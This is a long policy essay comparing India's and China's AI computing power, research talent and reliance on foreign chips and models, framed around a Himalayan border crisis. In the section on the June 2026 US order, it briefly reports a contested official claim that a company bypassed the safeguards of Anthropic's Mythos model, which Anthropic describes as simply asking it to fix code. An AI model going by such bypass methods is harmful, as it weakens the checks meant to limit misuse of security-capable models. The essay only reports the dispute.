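China has about 40 times the Mission's computing power (1.8 million divided by 45,000), though the ratio could be as low as 23 or as high as 84 if all the uncertainties favoured the same country. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises the ratio to about 62, with a range of 35 to 133. Both ratios somewhat understate China's lead, because the Mission's total counts onboarded chips, while most of the Chinese estimate comes from chips sold.

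The gap is similar when measured by electricity use. The world's AI chips drew more than 10 gigawatts (GW) in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11%, or a little over 1 GW. The Mission's chips would draw about 27 megawatts, roughly one-fortieth of China's total, if each used the H100's rated 700 watts.

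Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute are also uncertain. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An older Epoch AI dataset of large clusters put China's share at 15% in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that the Chinese entries in that dataset were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems.

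### Private and foreign data centres in India

India also has AI hardware outside the Mission's pool, but the best available count is poor. Introl's *India's GPU Infrastructure Revolution*, a blog post by a company that sells data-centre services, gives a figure of 80,000 GPUs in its title. The post also describes the Mission's onboarded chips as deployed, so its total is probably too high. If the 80,000 GPUs have the same mix as the Mission's chips, they amount to about 94,000 H100e, and China's lead falls from 40 times to 19.

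Data-centre power can't replace a count of AI chips, because most of India's data-centre capacity runs websites, banks and video streaming. Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres* (2025) put that capacity at 1.2 GW in April 2025, while The India Forum (2026) gives 2.2 GW for the same year. Comparing either figure with the roughly 1 GW that China's AI chips draw would wrongly suggest that India is ahead.

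Foreign companies' plans could add much more compute in India. Reliance, India's largest private company, is building a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat that Meta will lease (Ashish, 2026, *Meta and Reliance Industries Strike Deal for 168 MW AI Data Center*). The five largest American AI sites on Epoch AI's list hold between 790 and 1,240 H100e per megawatt. At those rates, and allowing for some of the power going to cooling, Jamnagar's first phase would hold between 90,000 and 210,000 H100e, or two to five times the Mission's pool.

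Google plans three data centres near Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with a combined capacity of 2.5 GW. By the same arithmetic, that is 1.3 to 3.1 million H100e, about as much computing power as all the AI chips inside China had at the end of 2025.

That figure is open to doubt. Business Today's *From Mumbai to Jamnagar, India's data centre map is rapidly expanding* (2026) puts the investment in the Visakhapatnam campus, which Google is developing with the Indian company AdaniConneX, at $15 billion over five years. Horinger cost about $38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that price, $15 billion would pay for about 400 MW, a sixth of what Google has planned. Across India, Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* found only 322 MW under construction, compared with more than 8 GW committed or planned.

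If Google does build it all, India would have roughly as much compute on its soil as China had in 2025. The ownership figures would hardly change, because Epoch AI credits chips to the company that owns them, and Google's would count as American even in India. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already own 71% of the world's AI compute.

Foreign companies may control what chips in India are used for. At Jamnagar, Reliance will own the building, but Meta will pay for the power and water and choose what to run. According to *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra* (2026), delivered to the same US commission that heard Lalwani and Madan, India's 2026 budget gives foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers around the world from Indian data centres. That offer attracts companies that want to sell computing power abroad. The India Forum argues that India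 is subsidising an industry that will bring few jobs and do little for its standing in AI.

New Delhi could still tax these sites, regulate them or cut off their electricity, but it would find it much harder to make Google's engineers train a model for the Indian army. Even the Mission's pool is partly under foreign control, since two of its suppliers resell Google's cloud and account for a fifth of the chips in the official table.

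China has the opposite arrangement with the million chips it rents. Chinese companies decide what those chips run, but foreign companies own them and keep them in countries such as Malaysia, where a change in American or local rules could end Chinese access. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips are much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over such a distance. That seems a weak reason, because the chips in a training run need fast links to one another but not to Beijing. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

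The narrow count is the most relevant for a border crisis, because a government can rely on chips that are on its own territory and belong to its own companies. *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race*, from the trade website Compute Forecast, reports that Yotta plans to install 95,000 more Nvidia GPUs in Delhi. If Yotta can finance them, they would therefore do more for India's position than a larger Google campus.

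### Whether the gap is widening, and for whom it matters

Chhabra, who worked on technology ties with India at the US National Security Council, told the commission that the AI gap between India and China "is widening at the frontier". The testimony includes no measurements, but growth in computing power supports the claim in absolute terms. Huawei's capacity at Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in March 2026 to 81,000 in August, an increase larger than all the computing power the Mission has onboarded since 2024.

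The ratio is harder to judge because nobody has published yearly totals for India. The Mission's count of onboarded chips rose by roughly 12% between mid-2025 and March 2026. In China, smuggled chips alone added 480,000 H100e during 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, about a quarter of the country's AI compute at the end of that year. So the ratio probably grew too. It may not keep growing, because the United States lets India buy chips that it bars China from buying, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

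Model scores cannot establish the size of China's lead. Sarvam gained ten points in one generation, which is real progress, but it started near the bottom, and Chinese labs were improving over the same months.

Chhabra also calls India a "powerhouse" in AI applications, the products built on top of models. If so, a gap at the frontier matters less to India than the ratios suggest. This argument has some merit, because an Indian hospital can use an open-weight model that someone else paid to train, and running a model for one customer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it. The Mission's idle GPUs also suggest that a shortage of chips is not what currently holds Indian developers back.

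Yet the testimony's examples, such as AI diagnosis for 800 million rural Indians, are things India might do one day, whereas it describes China as already deploying AI at scale. India may well be stronger in applications than in frontier models but still behind China in both.

Serving AI to a whole population also takes a lot of hardware, and measuring that hardware in H100e understates China's lead. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic, to satisfy American export rules, but very fast memory. Memory speed matters more for answering users' requests than for training, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at answering them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. If each counted as one H100, the stock inside China would be about 3.1 million H100e, closer to 70 times the Mission's stock than 40 times.

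Most military uses of AI need far less compute than the largest models do. A program that detects trucks in satellite images can be trained on a handful of GPUs in a few days, and either army could get many times that number from the GPUs its country already has.

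## Where Indian and Chinese AI researchers train and work

Almost 16% of the world's AI talent is of Indian origin, according to a white paper launched at the New Delhi AI summit and covered in IANS's *16 pc of world’s AI talent is of Indian origin* (2026). The Economist found that only about one in 200 lead authors at the largest AI conference of 2025 worked in India. These figures can both be right because "talent" includes users who get good work out of AI tools, application engineers who build products on models that others trained, and frontier researchers who can design and train large models themselves. India has many users and application engineers but very few frontier researchers, while China has plenty of all three.

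### Users and engineers

India's strongest result is for AI skills listed on LinkedIn profiles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Indian members list these skills at about three times the global average, while American members list them at twice that average. The measure combines simple skills, such as writing prompts, with engineering skills, such as building AI agents, and the simple ones have spread faster in India. It excludes China, where LinkedIn no longer runs a service.

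A survey reported by ETV Bharat, an Indian news site, shows no Indian lead over China in using AI at work. More than 80% of employees in each country do so at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide. Across whole populations, not just employees, Stanford HAI finds lower AI use in South Asia than in richer regions.

About 1% of India's LinkedIn members count as AI talent, a share that is similar to Canada's and has more than doubled since 2019. Many of these engineers work for foreign companies. *Structural Constraints and Strategic Trade-offs in India's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Narayan, 2026) counts over 1,700 "global capability centres" in India, offices where multinationals do their own engineering and back-office work. *The Country That Trains the World's AI Engineers — and Keeps Losing Them* (Kankar, 2026) reports that they employ 2.36 million people. The centres let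 engineers work on a global company's systems without emigrating. They also compete with Indian start-ups for staff, and the parent company normally owns what its engineers produce.

The older employer is the IT services industry, which sells programmers' time to foreign clients. Together with related outsourcing, it earns about $283 billion a year, or 7% of India's GDP. AI tools that write and test code threaten this business because they reduce the hours clients need to buy. *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an industry figure of 1,427 net job losses in the last quarter of 2025 and a survey in which 72% of Indian tech workers were considering a change of career.

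The job losses are tiny for an industry that employs millions, and the same article reports that software exports grew 8.2% in the 2025–26 financial year, to $221.4 billion. The industry is selling more but has stopped adding people, which could hurt India's supply of engineers later because graduates learn the trade in junior jobs. In the United States, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20% from its 2022 peak by September 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

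### Researchers

Stanford HAI also counts people who have published AI research, released models or data, or filed patents. India has 50,460 of them, second to the United States with 220,520. The dataset excludes China, so it can't support Kankar's claim that India has the world's second-largest pool of AI researchers. The requirements for inclusion are also fairly low, and only 18.5% of the Indians counted hold a doctorate, compared with 42% of the Americans.

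India accounts for a much larger share of all AI papers than of the most-cited ones. Authors in India contributed to 7.6% of computer science papers on AI in 2024, compared with 7.3% for authors in the United States and 17.8% for those in China. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers that year, four had an author in India, 41 had one in China and 46 had one in the United States. This may be partly because of where India's papers come from. Cavaglioni (2026), in an article for the data site AI World, names large private universities such as SRM and Vellore as important sources and does not mention the better-known Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs).

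The top conferences reject most submissions, so they are a closer test of frontier research. India supplied 1.4% of the papers at ten of them between 2018 and 2023, against China's 22.8%, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research*. At the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, The Economist found 2,152 lead authors working in China, 1,810 in the United States and 28 in India, the same number as in the United Arab Emirates. China had about 77 lead authors for every one in India, a wider gap than its lead of about 40 to one over the IndiaAI Mission in computing power.

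Counts like these depend on how analysts divide credit for joint papers. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes an analysis of another conference, ICLR, that first gave every institution full credit for each paper it contributed to. By that method, mainland China had about 44% of the papers from the top 50 institutions and the United States had 32%. When the analyst split the credit for joint papers, each country had about 28% of the total. Chinese academics also need conference papers for promotion, while the big American laboratories keep much of their work secret. These problems make it harder to compare China with the United States, but they are far too small to explain a ratio of 77 to one. The Indian count probably misses some capable people in companies, including those who trained Sarvam's models.

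### Who stays, who leaves and who returns

The best-known evidence on where researchers move comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It recorded where 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 had studied and where they worked, using the country of each person's first degree as a rough sign of origin. MacroPolo repeated the exercise for 2022, and The Economist applied the same method to almost 4,000 researchers who wrote a random sample of 600 papers from 2025.

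| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree in China, as a share of all authors | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Remained in China, as a share of those with a Chinese first degree | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Went back to China, as a share of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree | 12% | not reported | 28% |

China therefore produces a larger share of the field's researchers than it did in 2019 and keeps about twice the proportion of those it produces. Returning researchers contributed less to this than reports of prominent returnees suggest. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere.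 The 28% in the table is higher because it covers everyone with a foreign graduate degree, including people who went home soon after graduating.

DeepSeek is an example of how far China can get with researchers it trained itself. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Johnston and Zegart looked up the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. Just over half of those with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. Only 24% had any tie to the United States, and most of them had spent a single year there.

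In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven DeepSeek papers and their 356 authors. It found that 145 of the 271 people with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 lies between 41% and 65%, depending on where the other 85 worked. Foreign experience was more common among the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten of whom had a purely Chinese record. The 80 authors with American experience were the most cited group. The Economist writes that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. The two accounts are compatible if most of the people with foreign experience went abroad as visitors or interns, but Hoover's figures are evidence against calling DeepSeek entirely home-grown.

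India has a much worse record than China of keeping its top AI researchers. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, cited the first MacroPolo study as finding that 12% of the world's top AI researchers had taken their first degree in India and that none of them worked there. The 12% probably refers to a small elite within the sample, because the portal ranks India second to the United States as a place of origin, while China led the full sample. Graduates of Indian universities made up 11% of the researchers at American institutions in 2019. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of top researchers who came from India had fallen.

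The latest figure for India's net loss of AI researchers is small. Stanford HAI gives India a net flow of −16.9 AI authors and inventors for 2025, the worst of the 21 countries it tracks. The figure is a number of people averaged over 12 months, but newspapers have printed it without a unit, so it is easy to misread as a percentage. If the underlying counts are monthly, India lost about 200 people on balance that year, or 0.4% of its total. LinkedIn's data imply a loss of a little over 1% of India's AI workers a year.

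Such a small outflow seems inconsistent with the loss of the entire elite, probably because the best students leave straight after their first degree, before they have published anything, and so are never counted as Indian authors. If so, India loses most of its future frontier researchers at about age 22, and programmes to attract established scientists come too late to prevent it.

### Why China keeps more of them

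China now offers the doctoral places, experienced supervisors and chips that students need to learn to train large models, and about three-fifths of its graduates in the NeurIPS sample stayed there for further study. Students make up 47% of China's active AI researchers, compared with about 30% in the West. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China already has more active researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

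The Indian government's latest Economic Survey, as summarised by Narayan, notes that much of the skill in AI development can only be learned through practice. Yet the IndiaAI Mission gives researchers and students very little of its compute subsidy. An ambitious IIT graduate can therefore learn more about training models at a good American university, or earn more at a capability centre in Bengaluru, than by staying for an Indian doctorate.

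China also pays people to come back. The Qiming Plan, a state recruitment programme, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. The researchers who spoke to The Economist gave other reasons for returning, including a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families. Some complained about long hours and thought American research was still better.

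Beijing has also discouraged departures. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and other press reports said DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Such rules keep people in China but could deter researchers abroad from returning. India has no comparable restrictions, and they would be of little use there because students leave before anyone knows which of them will become important researchers.

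American policy has pushed in the same direction. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays and suspicion of Chinese researchers going back to 2018. The pressure has continued since 2025, with cuts to research funding and more uncertainty over visas. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its links to China.

The main change for Indians was a $100,000 charge on new petitions for the H-1B work visa, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. President Trump imposed the charge in September 2025, initially for a year. Indians receive roughly 70% of these visas. America's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on the same measure that puts India at −16.9. The charge came too late in 2025 to explain much of that fall.

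Tighter visas may keep more Indian engineers at home, but this won't make them frontier researchers. An American company that can't bring an engineer to California can hire them at its centre in Hyderabad, where the work still belongs to the company. India would gain salaries and experience from this, but it would need its own laboratories to gain researchers.

### The diaspora as a strategic reserve

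The summit white paper treats the number of people of Indian origin in AI as an advantage for India. A stronger version of the argument is that they are a strategic reserve whose skills India could draw on when it needed them.

Returnees can matter out of proportion to their numbers. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back to China, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI. Sarvam's founders have similar histories. Vivek Raghavan also has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and worked in the American chip-design software industry before spending years on Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. Pratyush Kumar took a doctorate at ETH Zurich and then worked for IBM and Microsoft's research arms in India. Another 28 people like them would double India's count of lead authors at NeurIPS.

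But both men were back in India well before the IndiaAI Mission existed, so they are poor evidence that the Mission can bring people home. A reserve is also useful only if somebody can call it up, and New Delhi has no authority over a researcher at Google, who may have an American passport, a mortgage and a contract that forbids outside work. In some fields, American export law would also forbid sharing what that researcher knows. The 87 Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States through years of suspicion show how firmly people settle. If emigrants do count as a reserve, China has the larger one, since about 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China.

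Timing is the main weakness of the idea that the diaspora could help India in a crisis. The Galwan clash lasted one night, and reinforcements followed within weeks. A researcher who arrived in India during those weeks would not have had time to get a security clearance, learn the army's data and build something that worked in Ladakh. Only people who had moved to India, or begun working with Indian institutions, years earlier could help.

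For that, India would need research posts with guaranteed computing time and many more funded doctoral places. The Mission's idle GPUs could provide the computing power. India would also need a legal way to bring emigrants into defence research. It does not allow dual citizenship, and emigrants who have become foreign citizens are barred from most government jobs.

Engineers already in India are a more practical reserve than researchers in California, whom the government would have to persuade to return. Adapting an existing model to pick out vehicles in satellite images is application engineering, which hundreds of thousands of people in India could learn to do. Most of them work for foreign companies or clients and have never handled military data. The defence ministry could give a few hundred of them security clearances and train them in peacetime, as armies do with reserve doctors and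 pilots.

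## Dependence on foreign chips and foreign models

An Indian engineer who adapts a model to find vehicles in satellite images will probably do it on an American chip. Nvidia and Google designed about 85% of the chips in the IndiaAI Mission's supplier table, and India does not yet make any AI chips of that class. If the engineer also starts from a foreign model, the work depends on a second foreign supplier. The United States refuses to sell China its best chips, so Chinese companies increasingly make their own.

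### From design to server

Making an AI chip takes several steps, usually in several countries. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits, and a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints them on silicon wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC or another packaging company then joins the processor and memory on a base with dense wiring. Server makers mount the finished chips on boards and add cooling and networking.

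Washington can interrupt almost all of this, including the steps in Asia. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to chips made abroad with certain American technology or software. Washington kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced computing chips when it rewrote its regulations in November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

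| Step | India's AI chips | Who could stop them | China's own AI chips | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google and other American firms | United States | Huawei and Chinese rivals | United States, in part, through design software |
| Fabrication | Mostly TSMC | United States, Taiwan, or China by blockade | SMIC | United States and allies, through machines and spare parts |
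| Memory | South Korean and American firms | United States, South Korea | CXMT, plus foreign stock | United States and South Korea, for the foreign part |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | United States, Taiwan, or China by blockade | Chinese firms | Nobody quickly |
| Servers | Foreign and some Indian assemblers | United States, through the chips inside | Huawei and other Chinese firms | Nobody quickly |

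Beijing's main way to cut off India's chip supply is to blockade Taiwan. It would be very unlikely to do that over a Himalayan valley, since the blockade would also cut off the United States. But a war over Taiwan would end deliveries to India even if India stayed out of it. New Delhi has no comparable way to cut off China's chips.

### American rules for India

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them. Exporters had to comply by 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. India was outside the most trusted group, so it faced a ceiling of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The Mission's onboarded chips, at about 45,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), could nearly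 have filled that quota.

The ceiling never took effect. The Trump administration announced days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule, though most of it remained in the regulations until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

President Trump and Prime Minister Modi met in Washington in February 2025 and launched a technology partnership called TRUST, for which Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) make policy recommendations. *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation* (Jaishankar and Bean) says that the leaders promised a roadmap for building AI infrastructure in India, and that this cooperation kept advancing while other parts of the relationship suffered. Later in 2025, Trump put 50% tariffs on Indian goods, partly to stop India from buying Russian oil.

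India and the United States announced an interim trade framework on 6 February 2026 that commits them to more trade in technology, including GPUs for data centres. Chhabra called this a positive step but argued that India should in return adopt export controls and checks on end users strict enough to keep American technology from reaching China.

Two weeks later, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) reports that India signed at the New Delhi AI summit. The top civil servant in India's electronics ministry signed the group's declaration and a bilateral addendum on AI on 20 February, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*. India is a full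 signatory but not a founder. India's World's *India Joins Pax Silica* lists ten founders, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, attended the launch but did not sign.

Signing improves India's standing in Washington but does not guarantee it chips, as Singapore's experience shows. The American rules of November 2026 added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries from which Washington thinks they may reach China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, lists the other four as Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. India is not among the five, nor is it in the older groups of countries for which the rule restores licensing, so an Indian company can still buy Nvidia's leading chips without the licence that a Singaporean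 one now needs.

One part of the rule does apply to Indian data centres. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the American government's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The Mission's suppliers may soon sell their idle capacity worldwide, but they could rent only that much to Chinese customers before the licence requirement applied. Nvidia will also require some cloud companies outside the United States to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

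### What India can make

India had committed at least $18 billion to semiconductors even before the cabinet approved Semicon 2.0. The country's first commercial chip factory, or fab, is a joint project of Tata Electronics and the Taiwanese foundry PSMC at Dholera in Gujarat. Chhabra told the US commission in February that the plant should start up by late 2026. It will make chips in the 28 to 110 nanometre (nm) range. The figure labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area. Nvidia last used a 28 nm process for its leading GPUs in 2015, while its H100 uses a 5 nm-class process.

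The Tata fab will therefore do little for AI training. It may still matter to the army, because older chips run radios, power supplies, engines and many weapons. Micron also has a plant in Gujarat, with Indian subsidies covering about 70% of the cost, but it assembles and tests memory chips that Micron makes elsewhere. India imports over 90% of its essential semiconductor inputs, and Chhabra compared India's one fab under construction with more than 40 in China.

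The government also wants an Indian GPU. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, said in January 2025 that India could have one in three to five years. The design is achievable because India has plenty of chip designers, many of them in the Indian offices of American companies. Manufacturing is harder because TSMC or Samsung would have to make a competitive GPU, using high-bandwidth memory from the same few suppliers that Nvidia uses. India could not lose access to a design it owned, but Washington could still stop the manufacturing.

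A supercomputer paid for by the UAE has a similar limit. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, announced at the February summit that it would install an 8-exaflop machine in India and keep the data under Indian jurisdiction. If G42 counts at 16-bit precision, the machine equals roughly 8,000 H100s and would add almost a fifth to the Mission's pool. Emirati money helps India spread the cost of its computing power but doesn't give it a second source of chips, because the processors come from Cerebras, a Californian company that has them made at TSMC.

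### China's replacement for Nvidia

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The newest, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's.

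SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the processors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. American controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so SMIC has to expose each layer several times on older ones, which is slow and ruins more chips. An Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware.

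Wafer supply is not the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that a large expansion of Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. Half of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make. Another 510,000, about a third of the total, use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and the remaining 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

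CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is expanding fast, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make the equivalent of around 1 million Nvidia H100s a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The forecast relies on guesses about factory yields and how much memory Huawei's rivals will take. It still seems safe to expect production with Chinese memory to grow, because Huawei's chips with slower memory show that it will ship a worse product rather than none.

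Packaging is the other weak point. SMIC's next process will raise density by only about 20%, so Huawei has to get most of its planned improvement by fitting more silicon into each package, and one fault can ruin the whole package. Huawei also links more chips together, and a system due at the end of 2026 connects 8,192 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei's software remains behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

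The IndiaAI Mission's whole pool of chips equals about 19 days of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. For India, this comparison is more telling than the one between Huawei and Nvidia, which suits the race between China and the United States.

American policy on selling Nvidia chips to China loosened and then tightened within the same year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales of the H200, a strong chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States. Beijing then held the chips back. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August and said the buyers had to keep most of their allowance,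 up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting China's permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Together, they have about 13 times the computing power of the Mission's pool. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

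Beijing is not desperate enough for computing power to let those chips in. It seems willing to let Chinese companies train on less hardware for now so that Huawei has customers and foreigners have less to cut off. Foreigners can still cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under the November rule, data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. India, by contrast, is taking on more American hardware each year.

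### The order of 12 June 2026

Washington's controls had nearly always concerned hardware. In June 2026 it applied them to finished AI models, and India was among the countries affected.

On 7 April the American laboratory Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws. Anthropic let only selected organisations use it, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the challenge "unprecedented", and India sought access, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026). In early June, NDTV Profit reported that India had joined a select group of countries with access. The Wire noted that Anthropic had not mentioned India when it announced about 150 new partner organisations.

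By then Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a government order barring every foreign national from both. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* describes the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which required a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner inside the United States. The ban covered Indian programmers in Texas and Anthropic's foreign employees.

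Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. Sorting users by nationality is hard when companies have built a model into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a business could violate such an order if an internal tool or automated agent passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. An official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The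 government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

Washington relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the interval ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. Mythos 5 stayed limited to chosen partners, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add foreign ones. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and cooperate on future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced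 AI models* (2026).

The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models would keep working. Any Indian organisation with access to Mythos Preview, a separate model, should therefore have kept it. The many Indians using Fable 5 did lose access to that model. India is the second-largest user of Anthropic's Claude service after the United States, with 5.8% of the total.

The order applied equally to British, Japanese and Indian users and was not aimed at India. They were not exempt even though their countries had signed the Pax Silica declaration. In one respect this is more worrying for New Delhi, because good relations with Washington offer no protection against an order that has nothing to do with India. "It completely changes things," the investor Aakrit Vaish said of India's plans for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can build, run and control without another's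 permission.

The legal basis also makes a repeat hard to predict. The November rule abolished the standing export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of advanced models, but Lutnick had needed only a letter to one company to act.

### Losing a model or losing chips during a border crisis

A chip embargo stops deliveries but leaves the chips already in Indian data centres running. Nvidia could withhold repairs and software updates, and the stock would shrink as parts failed. Suppose a tenth of the Mission's pool broke down each year and India could replace none of it. After *t* years it would have

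45,000 × 0.9ᵗ

India would have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s left after one year and 30,000 after four. The Ladakh standoff lasted a little over four years. After that long, India would have two-thirds of its present computing power, while China would have kept adding to its own.

A supplier can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, and restore it just as quickly, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. Users can also switch to another supplier, which chip buyers mostly can't. Switching may take minutes for someone who wants a letter translated, but weeks for a bank that has tested its security software with one particular model.

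Rented chips carry the same risk as hosted models, but American law has been slower to cover them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to computing power used over the internet, but the Senate has not passed it.

Losing access to foreign chips or models would not change what happened on the ground in a one-night clash like Galwan. India already has the few chips that military image analysis needs, and an army has good reason not to send the positions of its guns to a server in the United States. Losing a model could do harm in the following weeks, mostly away from the front. Some power companies, telephone networks and banks would have to watch for Chinese intrusions with weaker or unfamiliar tools, while Chinese hackers would still have Chinese models. A chip embargo would matter only if the standoff went on for years.

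Washington is unlikely to do either to India on purpose during a fight with China. It took India's side in 2020, and it wants a stronger India as a counterweight to Beijing. The 2025 tariffs raise some doubt because they show that an American president will put heavy pressure on India over an unrelated quarrel. A president who feared a wider war might also threaten to cut off technology to stop Indian troops from seizing heights as they did in August 2020. The most likely case is that Washington withdraws a model from all foreign users for its own reasons while Indian and Chinese soldiers happen to be facing each other.

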